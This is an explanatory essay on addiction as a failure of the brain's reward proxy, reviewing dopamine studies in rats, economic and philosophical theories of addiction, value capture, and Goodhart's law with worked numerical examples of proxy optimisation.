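A test with six of the rats suggests that the dose was large enough to matter to them. When they had to press a lever more and more times for each new reward, they kept working longer for remifentanil than for sugar. This makes the equal responses harder to explain, because even ordinary prediction-error learning seems to imply a stronger response to a cue for a more valuable reward. Delay might account for part of this, since the drug began to take effect about ten seconds after the infusion, while the sugar arrived as soon as its tone ended.

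The second experiment made the two rewards easier to compare. After pressing a lever, rats heard a sound that announced either water, the same amount of water plus remifentanil, or nothing. A control group received saline instead of the drug. The researchers recorded the neurons in a different chamber, where they gave no drug, so its immediate effects could not distort the results.

The drug-exposed rats went to the correct dispenser faster when they heard the drug sound than when they heard the sound for water alone. Their neurons also responded slightly more to the drug sound, but the same small difference appeared in the control rats, which had never had that sound paired with a drug. This difference probably came from the sounds themselves, because the researchers didn't vary which sound went with which reward from rat to rat.

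Drug exposure had a much broader effect. In both experiments, dopamine neurons in opioid-exposed rats fired more at rest than in rats that had never had the drug. They also responded more strongly to sugar or water and to the cues for it. When sugar failed to arrive, their firing dropped by about as much as in the other rats, so they could still produce a negative error for an ordinary reward.

Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids make dopamine neurons more excitable, which strengthens their response to everything the animal encounters where it takes the drug. They point to a similar effect in people with Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine develop problems with impulse control, and cues for natural rewards trigger more dopamine release in these patients than in others who take the same drugs.

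Results from one animal, rat 8, also hint that this general effect matters. It had taken remifentanil like the others but showed no special interest in the drug sound, and its neurons resembled those of rats that had never had the drug. Across the second experiment, stronger dopamine responses went with stronger reactions to the drug sound, though the researchers did not test whether one caused the other. But stronger responses to all cues can't explain why the rats responded especially quickly to the drug cue. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that other parts of the brain, which represent what leads to what, may direct the extra drive towards the drug.

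The experiments have other limits. They involved 22 rats, only two of them female. The electrodes recorded the firing of cells in the midbrain, but dopamine release at the ends of those cells' fibres may follow a somewhat different pattern. Recordings from a few dozen neurons also might not reveal a small or slow excess. In the worked example, the drug's value after 100 doses is only 16 per cent above that of an equal ordinary reward. Redish also built his model on cocaine, though he expected it to apply to opioids too. The results are strong evidence against a large, runaway response to opioid cues, but they do not rule out every version of the model.

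### Wanting and liking

A drug could corrupt dopamine's learning signal without giving more pleasure. Although people often call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical, the signal is a prediction error, which is different from pleasure. Someone who drinks the same excellent coffee every morning can enjoy it without any prediction error. In Redish's model, the value the learner assigns to the drug can triple while the reward from each dose stays the same, so the learner seeks the drug more often.

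The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish *liking*, the pleasure taken in a thing, from *wanting*, the pull towards it. They call wanting *incentive salience* because it makes a cue stand out and draws the animal to that cue. Wanting in this sense differs from a considered desire. A person may believe that a drug is no longer pleasant or worth taking, and wish to stop, but still feel a strong pull when they see a syringe. Redish regarded the learned value in his model as closer to wanting than to liking.

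*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that separated wanting from both pleasure and prediction. Rats learned that one cue came before a second cue, which came just before sugar. The first cue was the earliest sign of sugar, the second came when the rats were most eager and most often poked their noses into the dish, and the sugar itself gave the pleasure. Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine. A month later, the researchers recorded activity in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the reward system. Earlier amphetamine exposure, a fresh dose, or both mainly increased the response to the second cue, with no similar increase for the first cue or the sugar.

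This result fits an increase in wanting without an increase in liking. But that interpretation assumes the second cue measures wanting, and the reward was always sugar, so the result provides little evidence about how much people enjoy drugs. It supports treating pleasure and dopamine as separate candidates for the brain's proxy. A person could crave a drug intensely after the pleasure has faded, and a treatment that removed the pleasure might leave the craving intact.

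### Rival models

Zhang and colleagues attribute addiction to a change in how the brain uses values it has already learned. In their model, the pull of a cue depends on its learned value, V, and on a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's present state, such as hunger or intoxication. In the simplest version the pull is κ × V, so doubling κ doubles the pull at once, without new learning. In a second version, V + log κ, an unpleasant cue can become attractive. If κ is 5, a cue with a learned value of −1.3 has a pull of about 0.3. The researchers tested this idea with rats that had learned to associate a tone with a solution three times as salty as seawater. They then depleted the rats' sodium for the first time. Neurons in the ventral pallidum now responded to the tone as strongly as to a tone for sugar, even before the rats had tasted salt again. Ordinary temporal-difference learning cannot explain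 this, because the rats had no new reward to learn from. In this model, drugs cause addiction by permanently raising κ for drug cues. This could explain why a cue can set off a relapse long after someone has stopped. However, a theory that lets κ vary freely for each reward could fit many results after the fact.

Dezfouli and colleagues keep Redish's surge, but in their model the brain also judges each reward against a background level, which normally equals the average of recent rewards. Repeated cocaine use pushes this level too high, and natural rewards slowly bring it back down. The drug's value climbs for a long time but stops once the background level has risen enough to cancel the surge. The model therefore allows blocking. In the simulations, an electric shock deterred drug-taking early on but not after long use, although it continued to deter seeking a natural reward. A longer history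 of drug use also made the simulated user more impatient, because a high background level makes waiting less appealing. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The model implies that a punishment immediately after the drug would not deter even a new user, which they doubt. It also implies that cues lose their value once the drug is gone, so it cannot explain why people relapse after their drug-seeking has died away.

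Some studies of cocaine support the idea of a weakened response to ordinary rewards. An imaging study by Anna Konova and colleagues, summarised in Neuroscience News's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, found that people with cocaine addiction had weaker brain signals for the difference between expected and actual rewards. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes a similar result in rats that had given themselves cocaine. Their dopamine neurons responded weakly and at imprecise times to unexpected rewards, and did not reduce their firing when an expected reward failed to arrive. These findings do not directly test Redish's surge, which applies only when a learner receives a drug, but they show that his original model was incomplete because it treats all other learning as normal. Lehmann and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger responses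 after opioids. The drug, the time since the last dose and the place of testing may all affect the result.

In 2008 Redish, Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson proposed that addiction has no single cause. Their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* lists ten vulnerabilities in the way brains make decisions. One is the runaway value of a drug-taking habit. Others include giving too little weight to delayed consequences, planning from mistaken expectations, and misjudging what kind of situation one is in. Two people could therefore need different treatments for what looks like the same addiction. The approach can also explain addictions that involve no drug, and Clark describes how Redish and colleagues applied it to gambling. A large early win produces a strong positive error, and a gambler may treat later losses as belonging to a different situation, so the losses do not reduce the value attached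 to winning. In one group of people with gambling disorder, 26 per cent recalled a big win the first time they gambled, though people may remember wins better than losses. With ten possible faults to choose from, a theorist can explain almost any case unless they specify beforehand which fault to expect.

### How much of the "hijacked signal" survives

The best-supported claim is that drugs can raise dopamine artificially. Clark reports that injected stimulants raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of animals at least fivefold, while food raised it by 37 per cent in a study that compared the two. Steinberg's experiment also makes it reasonable to believe artificial dopamine activity can cause learning. The weakest claim is that every dose keeps raising the value of drug cues, without limit and without affecting anything else. Evidence of blocking with cocaine and the recordings after opioids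 both count against it.

If addiction is understood as proxy failure, any false value that the brain learns from a drug is a failure, even without runaway learning. In Redish's model, R = 1 means that the drug registers as a reward worth 1, even if it does the person no good. Normal learning won't correct this, because it only adjusts the brain's estimate to match the reward signal. In reinforcement learning terms, R is then a reward set too high, while D is a fault in the learning rule. Evidence against D therefore doesn't rule out that addiction begins with a false R.

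But a false R is a less complete explanation. It gives the drug a fixed, finite value, which a good enough alternative could exceed, and it does not explain why use becomes harder to stop with experience. In the rival models, that difficulty comes from wider changes, such as a stronger pull from cues or a weaker response to ordinary rewards. Gambling disorder is also hard to explain with any theory based only on drug chemistry, since gambling involves no dopamine-raising substance.

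## Whether addiction is a failed proxy, a change of values or a choice

Recordings from dopamine neurons can show that a drug distorts learning, but not that a person who takes it has given up something better. Showing that also requires a view of what is good for the person, and researchers who agree about dopamine disagree about this. Some believe that drugs corrupt the brain's system for assigning value. Others believe that people who take drugs are getting what they prefer, at least for the moment, or are making the best of poor options.

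### A corrupted valuation system

In John and colleagues' account, a drug makes the brain overrate drug-taking, which then crowds out activities that do more for the person. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, applies this idea to markets. Companies sell products engineered to amplify dopamine release, and many people see this as a legitimate response to what customers want. Sacco objects that an organism's underlying goal is survival and health, so economists who treat utility as the goal are mistaking a proxy for the goal.

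If this is right, the learner does give up the good for the signal. But the argument has trouble separating addiction from ordinary learning, as the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) points out in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on John and colleagues. He notes that the same neural process ranks harmful and useful activities. Evolution has made alcohol less attractive in some populations, but within one lifetime people have only patterns of reward to guide them.

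### Drug use as a preference

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, deny that anything has been corrupted. They call people rational if they follow a consistent plan to get the most utility over time. Utility at any moment depends on how much of a drug the person takes, c, on other goods, and on a stock of past use, S. The stock grows with each dose and fades at a rate δ:

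change in S = c − δS

A good is potentially addictive for someone if taking more now leads that person to take more later. Past use must therefore make another dose more attractive. This isn't sufficient, because a person who looks ahead also sees that the harm grows with S. Near a steady level of use, the good is addictive if

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here σ is the person's impatience, a is how much past use adds to the benefit of another dose, and b is how quickly the harm steepens as S grows. Suppose δ is 0.3, a is 2 and b is 1.4. For a patient person with σ = 0.05, the left side is 1.3, so the drug isn't addictive. For someone with σ = 0.2, the left side is 1.6, so the drug is addictive.

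When the effect of past use is strong enough, there is a tipping point in how much past use a person has accumulated. Use falls to nothing below that point and climbs to a high level above it. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke or take cocaine in small, steady amounts. It also explains how a temporary strain can have permanent effects, since a bad year may push someone past the tipping point.

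On Becker and Murphy's theory, addiction is not a proxy failure, because the person hasn't given up the good for a signal of it. They accept that many people with addictions are miserable, but argue that the misery often came first, from an event such as a divorce or a death, and that these people would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using.

Smokers seem to look ahead. Becker and Murphy report that cigarette consumption per person fell by an estimated 34 per cent in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Their theory also predicts that people will cut down before an expected price rise, because smoking less today makes it easier to smoke less later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* calls the earlier evidence for this prediction very fragile and offers a better test, using cigarette taxes that US states had passed but not yet brought into force.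 Consumption fell when states announced a future tax rise.

This is good evidence that smokers consider the future, but weaker evidence that they smoke as much as they want to, since a smoker who wants to quit also has a reason to cut down before the tax takes effect. Some people even pay to restrict their own choices, for example by enrolling in a course to stop smoking. Becker and Murphy mention rival theories that explain such steps as one part of a personality trying to restrain another. In their own theory, a person's present and future choices belong to a single plan, so the person should not need to guard against a later self.

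The dispute affects policy. If addiction is rational in this sense, a government should regulate drugs only because of the harm users do to other people. If users are failing by their own standards, the government has a further reason to regulate them.

### A preference that does not last

Ainslie looks for the failure in the timing of preferences. He proposes calling an addictive proxy a *hijacker* when people prefer it only temporarily. A goal is an objective that survives these temporary preferences. A stable preference for a drug would be indistinguishable from an ordinary goal, except perhaps by its eventual effect on fitness.

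One mechanism he considers is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward rises steeply just before it arrives. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the value of the reward on arrival, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a drug is worth 40, staying sober brings a benefit worth 100 three days later, and k is 1 per day. Ten days before the drug is available, it is worth 40/11, or about 3.6, and the benefit of staying sober is worth 100/14, or about 7.1. The person resolves to abstain. One day before, both are worth 20. When the drug is at hand it is worth 40 and sobriety only 25, so the person takes it.

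This reversal doesn't occur if each day of delay reduces value by a fixed percentage. At 20 per cent per day, sobriety would be worth 51 when the drug is at hand, and it would be worth more than the drug both then and at every earlier point.

Ainslie's other mechanism is a burst of appetite. A drug or strong emotion can briefly make a reward more powerful, and people seem not to anticipate some of their future appetites. In *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"* (2011), the psychologist Marc Lewis connects this with brain imaging, citing a study in which drug users' craving and reward-circuit activity both peaked just before they received the drug and declined immediately afterwards.

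Ainslie's test requires no outside standard of health, because its standard is what people themselves want most of the time. However, a preference's authority then depends on how long it lasts. A contented, lifelong preference for heroin would count as a goal, however much damage it did. And if someone put up with a bad job for years and felt able to leave for only one afternoon, their courage that afternoon would count as a hijacking.

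The philosopher Neil Levy suggests how a corrupted signal could produce temporary preferences. In *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014), he observes that getting an illegal drug can involve raising money, finding a dealer and driving to a secluded place. An irresistible urge seems unlikely to control such a long and flexible series of actions. Levy thinks that during this time the person judges that taking the drug is best.

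In Levy's explanation, a cue for the drug conflicts with the brain's existing model, which includes the judgement that the person should abstain. The mismatch is a large prediction error, which the brain reduces by revising the judgement. In a different setting, the person again judges that they should abstain. Levy still calls this a loss of control because the person hasn't learned anything new that would justify the change. He admits that the underlying theory of the brain is somewhat speculative.

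### A choice among available options

The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks addiction can be understood without any special fault in the brain. As Lewis explains, Heyman distinguishes a "local" choice, which compares only the options available now, from a "global" choice, which compares whole patterns of behaviour over time. Repeated drug use lowers the value of both the drug and its alternatives, but the drug can remain the better option on each occasion.

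A made-up example shows how this could happen. Let x be the share of recent days on which someone took heroin. A day with heroin is worth 10 − 6x, and a day without it is worth 7 − 6x. Heroin is always worth 3 more that day, so a person who compares only today's options always takes it. But after a long run of use, x is 1 and each day is worth only 4, while someone who never uses gets 7 a day. The person loses the better outcome by comparing days one at a time, even if every signal they receive is accurate.

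The philosopher Hanna Pickard also treats drug use in addiction as a choice. She stresses that drugs can relieve distress and that many users have few better ways to relieve it. If she is right, a person might take a drug for a real benefit and still be doing badly.

Lewis objects that Heyman leaves out what makes the immediate option so hard to refuse. A man with an alcohol problem can plan a route home that avoids every bar, remind himself of the consequences, and still end the evening drinking. Lewis thinks an explanation of addiction can include both the brain and choice, because brain processes are part of how people choose.

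The philosopher Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, who helped develop the distinction between wanting and liking, take a similar middle position in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*. They argue that addictive desires are very difficult to resist but not impossible. They recall William James's example of a drinker who claimed he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. They point out that real people would go around the cannon or wait for a lull, and that smokers on aeroplanes wait until they land.

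Holton and Berridge also think that ordinary choice cannot explain relapse. People who have been through withdrawal no longer need the drug to avoid withdrawal symptoms, and they know better than anyone what addiction is like. Yet they are much more likely to go back to drugs than people who have never used them are to start. Holton and Berridge attribute this to a strong desire that persists even when the person sees nothing good in the drug. The desire works more like an intention than like one consideration among others, since it leads to action unless the person stops it. So a person may take the drug while still judging it better not to, which Levy's theory does not allow.

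| Explanation | Does the person give up the good for the signal? | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted valuation | Yes, when a false value displaces something better | Heavy users readily drop the drug for an ordinary reward |
| Rational addiction | No, because the drug is part of what the person prefers | People pay to remove their own future options |
| Temporary preference | Yes, for as long as the preference lasts | The drug is as attractive from a distance as it is up close |
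| Choice among options | Sometimes, by neglecting long-run effects | Better options and higher stakes make no difference |
| Desire that is hard to resist | Often, although the person could have resisted | People who know the costs and are past withdrawal rarely relapse |

### Rats with an alternative to cocaine

In many experiments on addiction, an animal can take a drug or do nothing. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between two rewards. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day, the rats tried each lever twice and then chose between them eight times. Overall, 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. In the main group of 43 rats, the preference was clear by the second day.

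Thirst did not explain the rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine, because they preferred cocaine to plain water. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half of what would cause convulsions, did not reverse the preference. Delaying the saccharin until after the cocaine would have taken effect did not reverse it either. The preference grew stronger when both rewards required eight presses instead of two.

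The most important test comes from the eleven rats with the most cocaine experience. They could take cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their average daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. When they later had a choice, none preferred cocaine. This is hard to reconcile with Redish's original model, in which the drug's value grows until it exceeds that of every alternative, and it fits Heyman's view better.

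However, saccharin falsely signals food, as aspartame does. The rats were therefore choosing between two stand-ins, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would choose what was good for them. They chose sugar of similar sweetness just as often, so saccharin's lack of calories made no obvious difference. Lenoir and colleagues speculate that intense sweetness could overwhelm self-control because mammals evolved where sugar was scarce.

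The rats still chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measured how much more they valued sweetness by raising the work required for saccharin-sweetened water in steps, up to 16 times that required for cocaine, until each rat chose the two equally often. It concluded that cocaine is worth less than saccharin to most rats. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a review, reports that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have a wider choice.

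### Company instead of drugs

Social contact is a more convincing example of a real good than saccharin. In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues tested whether rats would choose social contact over drugs. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that the researchers first housed rats in pairs. One rat in each pair then learned to work for access to its partner, and could choose between the partner and a drug injection.

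Studies with this method have found that access to company reduces rats' use of methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises a 2021 cocaine study by Venniro and colleagues in which all the rats chose company every time unless the researchers delayed it considerably or combined it with a punishment. The effect of delay suggests that a good alternative may not curb drug use if it arrives too late, as Ainslie would expect.

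Alcohol gave the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol over company, regardless of their sex, whether they lived alone, whether the partner was familiar, or how long the visit lasted. A separate group of researchers also found that rats preferred alcohol. It is unclear why the results for alcohol differ from those for cocaine and heroin, though the experiments gave the drugs by different routes. So the cocaine and heroin results don't justify a general claim that company protects against drugs.

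Who the company is may also matter. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on drug use, describes group-housed rats that took less cocaine if their cagemates had never taken it.

Social contact probably competes with drugs partly through the same reward system. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* identified neurons that became active when rats met young rats. When rats could activate these neurons artificially, they worked to do so, so even the signal for social contact can be produced without the contact.

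### People whose circumstances change

People have more alternatives than laboratory rats, and more ways to restrict their own behaviour. Holton and Berridge report, drawing on Heyman's analysis of national surveys, that most people with addictions get over them by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Heyman argues that most of those who remain addicted have other psychiatric illnesses. These recoveries count strongly against the claim that addiction permanently removes choice, but they don't show that stopping was easy, or that those who stopped had preferred the drug until then.

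Becker and Murphy, citing research by Lee Robins and colleagues, write that most US soldiers who became addicted to drugs during the Vietnam War ended their addiction after returning home. Many others did not, and some switched from drugs to alcohol.

Almost every explanation can account for this. Heyman can point to better options at home, and Becker and Murphy to the end of a period of extreme stress. Someone who thinks addiction corrupts a signal can say that the soldiers had left behind the places and people that triggered their craving. Going home changed all these things at once, so the case doesn't show which of them mattered. But some soldiers turned to alcohol, which suggests that some had been using drugs to relieve distress and still needed relief.

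Pilots and anaesthetists are a clearer test of incentives. After an employer discovers their addiction, they often have to pass frequent, random drug tests to keep their jobs. Holton and Berridge describe them as remarkably good at giving up. They have unusually valuable careers to protect, so the same approach might work much less well for someone without a job. But their success shows that people can overcome strong desires when the stakes are high and clear.

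*Contingency management* applies this principle to treatment by giving people money or vouchers for staying off a drug. Heyman sees the benefits of such programmes as evidence for choice, but they are also compatible with a corrupted signal, since vouchers can work under Redish's model too. It would be more useful to test whether people stay abstinent after the payments end. If they do, the programme may have given them time to find other rewards, whereas if they relapse, they probably abstained only because the payments were worth more to them than the drug.

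*What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining payments with rewards that matter to the individual patient, although it presents the idea as hypothetical. The payments also depend on a proxy, because a clean test stands in for recovery. Someone could pass an infrequent test by timing their drug use around it, which the random tests for pilots make harder.

Taxes and bans apply to everyone, including people who have never sought treatment. Becker and Murphy estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes reduces smoking by about 6 per cent in the long run. They expect a lasting rise in price to have more effect than a brief police crackdown, because habits take time to change. They cite a finding that even small changes in US state taxes on liquor have a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, a disease common among heavy drinkers. Higher taxes could reduce these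 deaths because heavy drinkers cut down or because fewer people become heavy drinkers, and only the first would be evidence that people can resist an established addiction.

On balance, the behaviour of rats and people supports a position close to Holton and Berridge's. Drug-taking responds to alternatives, prices and threats far too often to be purely compulsive, but people who want to stop relapse too often for rational addiction to be the whole explanation. Whether a learner gives up the good for the signal therefore depends on what else it can get, how soon, and what it must sacrifice or risk to get the signal.

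### When a score becomes a value

People can also pursue a signal at the expense of a richer good without taking drugs. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on holiday with one of his relatives. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target.

Nguyen (2024) calls this phenomenon *value capture*. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. They encounter a simpler version of those values in their surroundings, often as a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own circumstances.

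A person can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier might count steps for a few months, then ask whether the walking has helped and change the target if it hasn't. By contrast, a scholar may sincerely say that she values wisdom but judge every article by its citations. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the scholar still professes the value but uses citation counts to apply it.

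Incentives alone don't amount to capture. Nguyen draws on a study of a magazine's ranking of American law schools, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Many schools gave up distinctive aims, such as serving poor communities, because a fall in the rankings cost them donations and applicants. Their administrators may have kept their old values and had no choice. But many students came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake and stopped asking what kind of lawyer they hoped to become.

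Many people with addictions still value what they are losing to the drug and wish they could stop. A person under value capture may have no such wish, because the standard by which they would judge the loss has changed. Ainslie's test would not detect a problem if the new preference lasted for years, and Becker and Murphy would see only another preference. Capture also does not require a chemical fault in learning. Ainslie offers a possible reason why a clear score can displace a goal without one. Abstract goals are hard to observe, and a proxy that is easy to read and stands out from its rivals can become rewarding in itself, even if it predicts nothing.

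People buy a Fitbit partly because they hope it will change what motivates them, but Nguyen doesn't think their consent settles whether the change is good for them. He objects to the values they end up with. Institutions design metrics to be easy to count and compare across large numbers of people, so the metrics are unlikely to suit any particular person. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale for rock climbing, and he started to enjoy climbing when he looked for elegant climbs instead. Someone captured by the scale would have ignored the misery. He accepts that a ready-made value can sometimes be worth adopting despite the poor fit, because it saves effort and makes people easier to understand.

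### What goes wrong when someone maximises a proxy

The philosopher Sven Neth agrees that something is wrong in such cases but thinks it is unclear what. Every proxy leaves something out, and people may still decide better with a simple measure than with values too complicated to apply. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

His answer uses a model in which resources are limited and the proxy ignores some features that matter. Maximising the proxy eventually drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on one could be used to raise the proxy. Whether this is harmful depends on two conditions.

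*Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best achievable situation, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* is more demanding and holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

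Neth's numerical example can be adapted to the step counter. Let x be fitness and y be friendship, neither of which can fall below 0. Their total value is x + y, and limited time requires that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best life has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises only fitness ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximising fitness | Change |
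|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

The same obsession harms a person who was doing well in both respects and slightly helps a person who was doing poorly. Both end up about 2.4 below the best possible life. Neth calls this shortfall the *ideal proxy loss*. It would be worth giving up as much as that to work out one's full values and pursue them instead.

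Neth's calculation makes the complaint about value capture more precise, but it applies to the long run and reveals little about someone who walks a bit more and then stops. It also assumes a fixed standard of value. If the step counter has really changed what a person cares about, that person may see in the same figures a rise in fitness from 3 to 4.25. The calculation shows how much is lost by the old standard, but arguing that the old standard still matters requires something like Nguyen's evidence of boredom and misery.

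One remedy Neth considers is to pursue a proxy only until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, not an exact measure of value. He warns that this can still be difficult, because harm may arrive late or have other causes. For a captured person, noticing the harm may be most of what it takes to stop, since anyone can take off a wristband. A person with an addiction may have noticed the harm long ago and still need a drug test, a higher price or better company to refuse the next dose.

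## Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal, and why rare large errors matter

A step count can be a poor guide to health in several ways. The counter may miscount. A moderate count may go with good health, but a very high one with injured knees. The wearer may shake the wristband to reach the daily target, and if an employer pays for steps, staff may strap their wristbands to a dog. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such cases into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper does not discuss addiction, so matching addiction to these categories takes some interpretation.

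*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Anyone who picks the options that score highest on the proxy also picks options whose errors happened to be high. A coach who signs the winner of a single race will probably get a fast runner who was also having a good day, and who is likely to run slower next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because every inexact measure has it. It explains little about addiction, though. Someone who repeats whatever felt best last weekend may be mildly disappointed, but a few more weekends will correct the estimate. A drug produces the same false signal with the next dose, so repeating the experience doesn't correct the error.

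*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated than it looked, as when a curve looks straight over a short range and a forecast based on a straight line goes wrong further out. In other cases the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle, so the damage at its highest readings is worse than those readings would lead us to expect. Extremal failure fits the start of addiction well. Drugs can raise dopamine far more than food does, and there was no selection pressure for the signal to be accurate at levels that food never produces.

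In *causal* failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A company that builds many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind there. A teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique may raise their marks on two tests but make each test a poorer guide to the other. The simplest form is setting the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the marks in the register. Taking a drug to feel better is similar, if we treat the person as the regulator, because the drug changes the signal without changing what the signal normally indicates. Tolerance resembles the windmill case, since repeated use changes the system that produces the signal.

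*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's main example is a story from colonial India, much like the Hanoi rat bounty, in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The other agent can also do harm without changing anything in the world. Suppose a supplier knows that a buyer will choose the bid with the highest score and that the scores contain errors. The supplier can submit only bids where an error in its favour would coincide with a large profit. The buyer then picks the bids with favourable errors, which are the profitable ones for the supplier. In addiction, this variant covers dealers and companies that exploit cravings, but not the drug itself, which has no goals.

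The variants often occur together. The failure in Hanoi was adversarial because the tail-cutters had their own aims, and causal because they produced tails without reducing the number of rats. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories are useful mainly because they call for different remedies. For example, taking more measurements reduces noise but doesn't stop people from farming rats.

### A noisy proxy that still helps

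The regressional case has an exact solution when both the goal and the error follow a bell curve. Let G be the goal value of an option, with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy M adds an independent error e with the same mean and variance:

M = G + e

Suppose an option scores 4. The goal and the error have identical distributions, so on average each contributed half of the score, and the expected goal value is 2. More generally, the expected goal value of an option with score m is

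m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(e)]

which here equals m/2. The actual value can be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, but the chance that an option with a score of 4 is worse than average is only about 0.2 per cent.

An option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and an option that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. The gap between score and goal therefore grows with harder selection, but with this kind of error, choosing the higher score always improves the expected result.

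### One badly wrong option in 10,000

Now suppose the proxy score equals the goal value, except that each option has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a false bonus of 10. Goal values still follow the same bell curve. This proxy looks much better than the noisy one, because its correlation with the goal across all options is about 0.995, compared with 0.71. The table shows the expected goal value of the top scorer as the number of options grows.

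| Number of options | Chance that at least one has a false bonus | Expected goal value with rare false bonuses | Expected goal value with the noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.48 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.94 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.59 | 2.72 |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 0.92 | 2.91 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 1.50 | 3.10 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 2.51 | 3.44 |

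As the search widens, the best option without a false bonus improves slowly, from an expected value of 3.24 among 1,000 such options to 3.85 among 10,000. The chance that at least one option has a false bonus rises much faster. An option with a false bonus is nearly always selected, because it scores about 10 while the others rarely reach 5. If only one option has a false bonus, its expected goal value is 0, the same as that of an option picked at random.

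The winner's expected value peaks at around 900 options. Beyond that, the added risk of picking an option with a false bonus outweighs the slight improvement in the best option without one. Among 10,000 options, the result depends almost entirely on whether any of them happens to have a false bonus. The winner is worth 3.85 on average in the 37 per cent of searches where none does, and about 0.28 in the rest.

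The expected goal value recovers under still harder selection because all the false bonuses are the same size. A million options include about 100 with a bonus. Each of these gets the same 10 extra points, so the one with the highest goal value wins, and it is about as good as the best of 100 options without a bonus. If the bonuses varied, part of the winner's lead would come from an unusually large bonus. If their sizes had a heavy tail, the largest bonus would usually decide the winner, and the expected goal value would return to 0.

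A drug resembles one of these rare options, and a company that tests thousands of products is far more likely to find one than a person who tries a few.

The peak is also easy to miss in testing. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose two proxies agree except in the top fraction δ of their scores, and goal values have a limited range. The expected results can then differ by at most that range multiplied by

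1 − (1 − δ)^N

This is the chance that at least one of the N answers falls in the top fraction. It stays small until N approaches 1/δ, which is 10,000 in the example. We would therefore learn very little about a search through 10,000 options from a test with 100.

### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between proxy and goal among the options with the highest proxy values, as that group is narrowed to a smaller and smaller share of all options. If the correlation falls to about zero, further optimisation is useless, which they call a *weak* Goodhart effect. If it becomes negative, further optimisation does harm, which they call a *strong* effect.

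They found that the result depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a bell curve, they become rare extremely fast. Under an exponential distribution, each equal step further out makes them rarer by the same factor. Under a power law, they become rare much more slowly. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 cases and an error above 100 once in a million. The table gives El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results for errors that are independent of the goal.

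| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Result of harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off (weak effect) |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising, while the correlation falls to zero very slowly |
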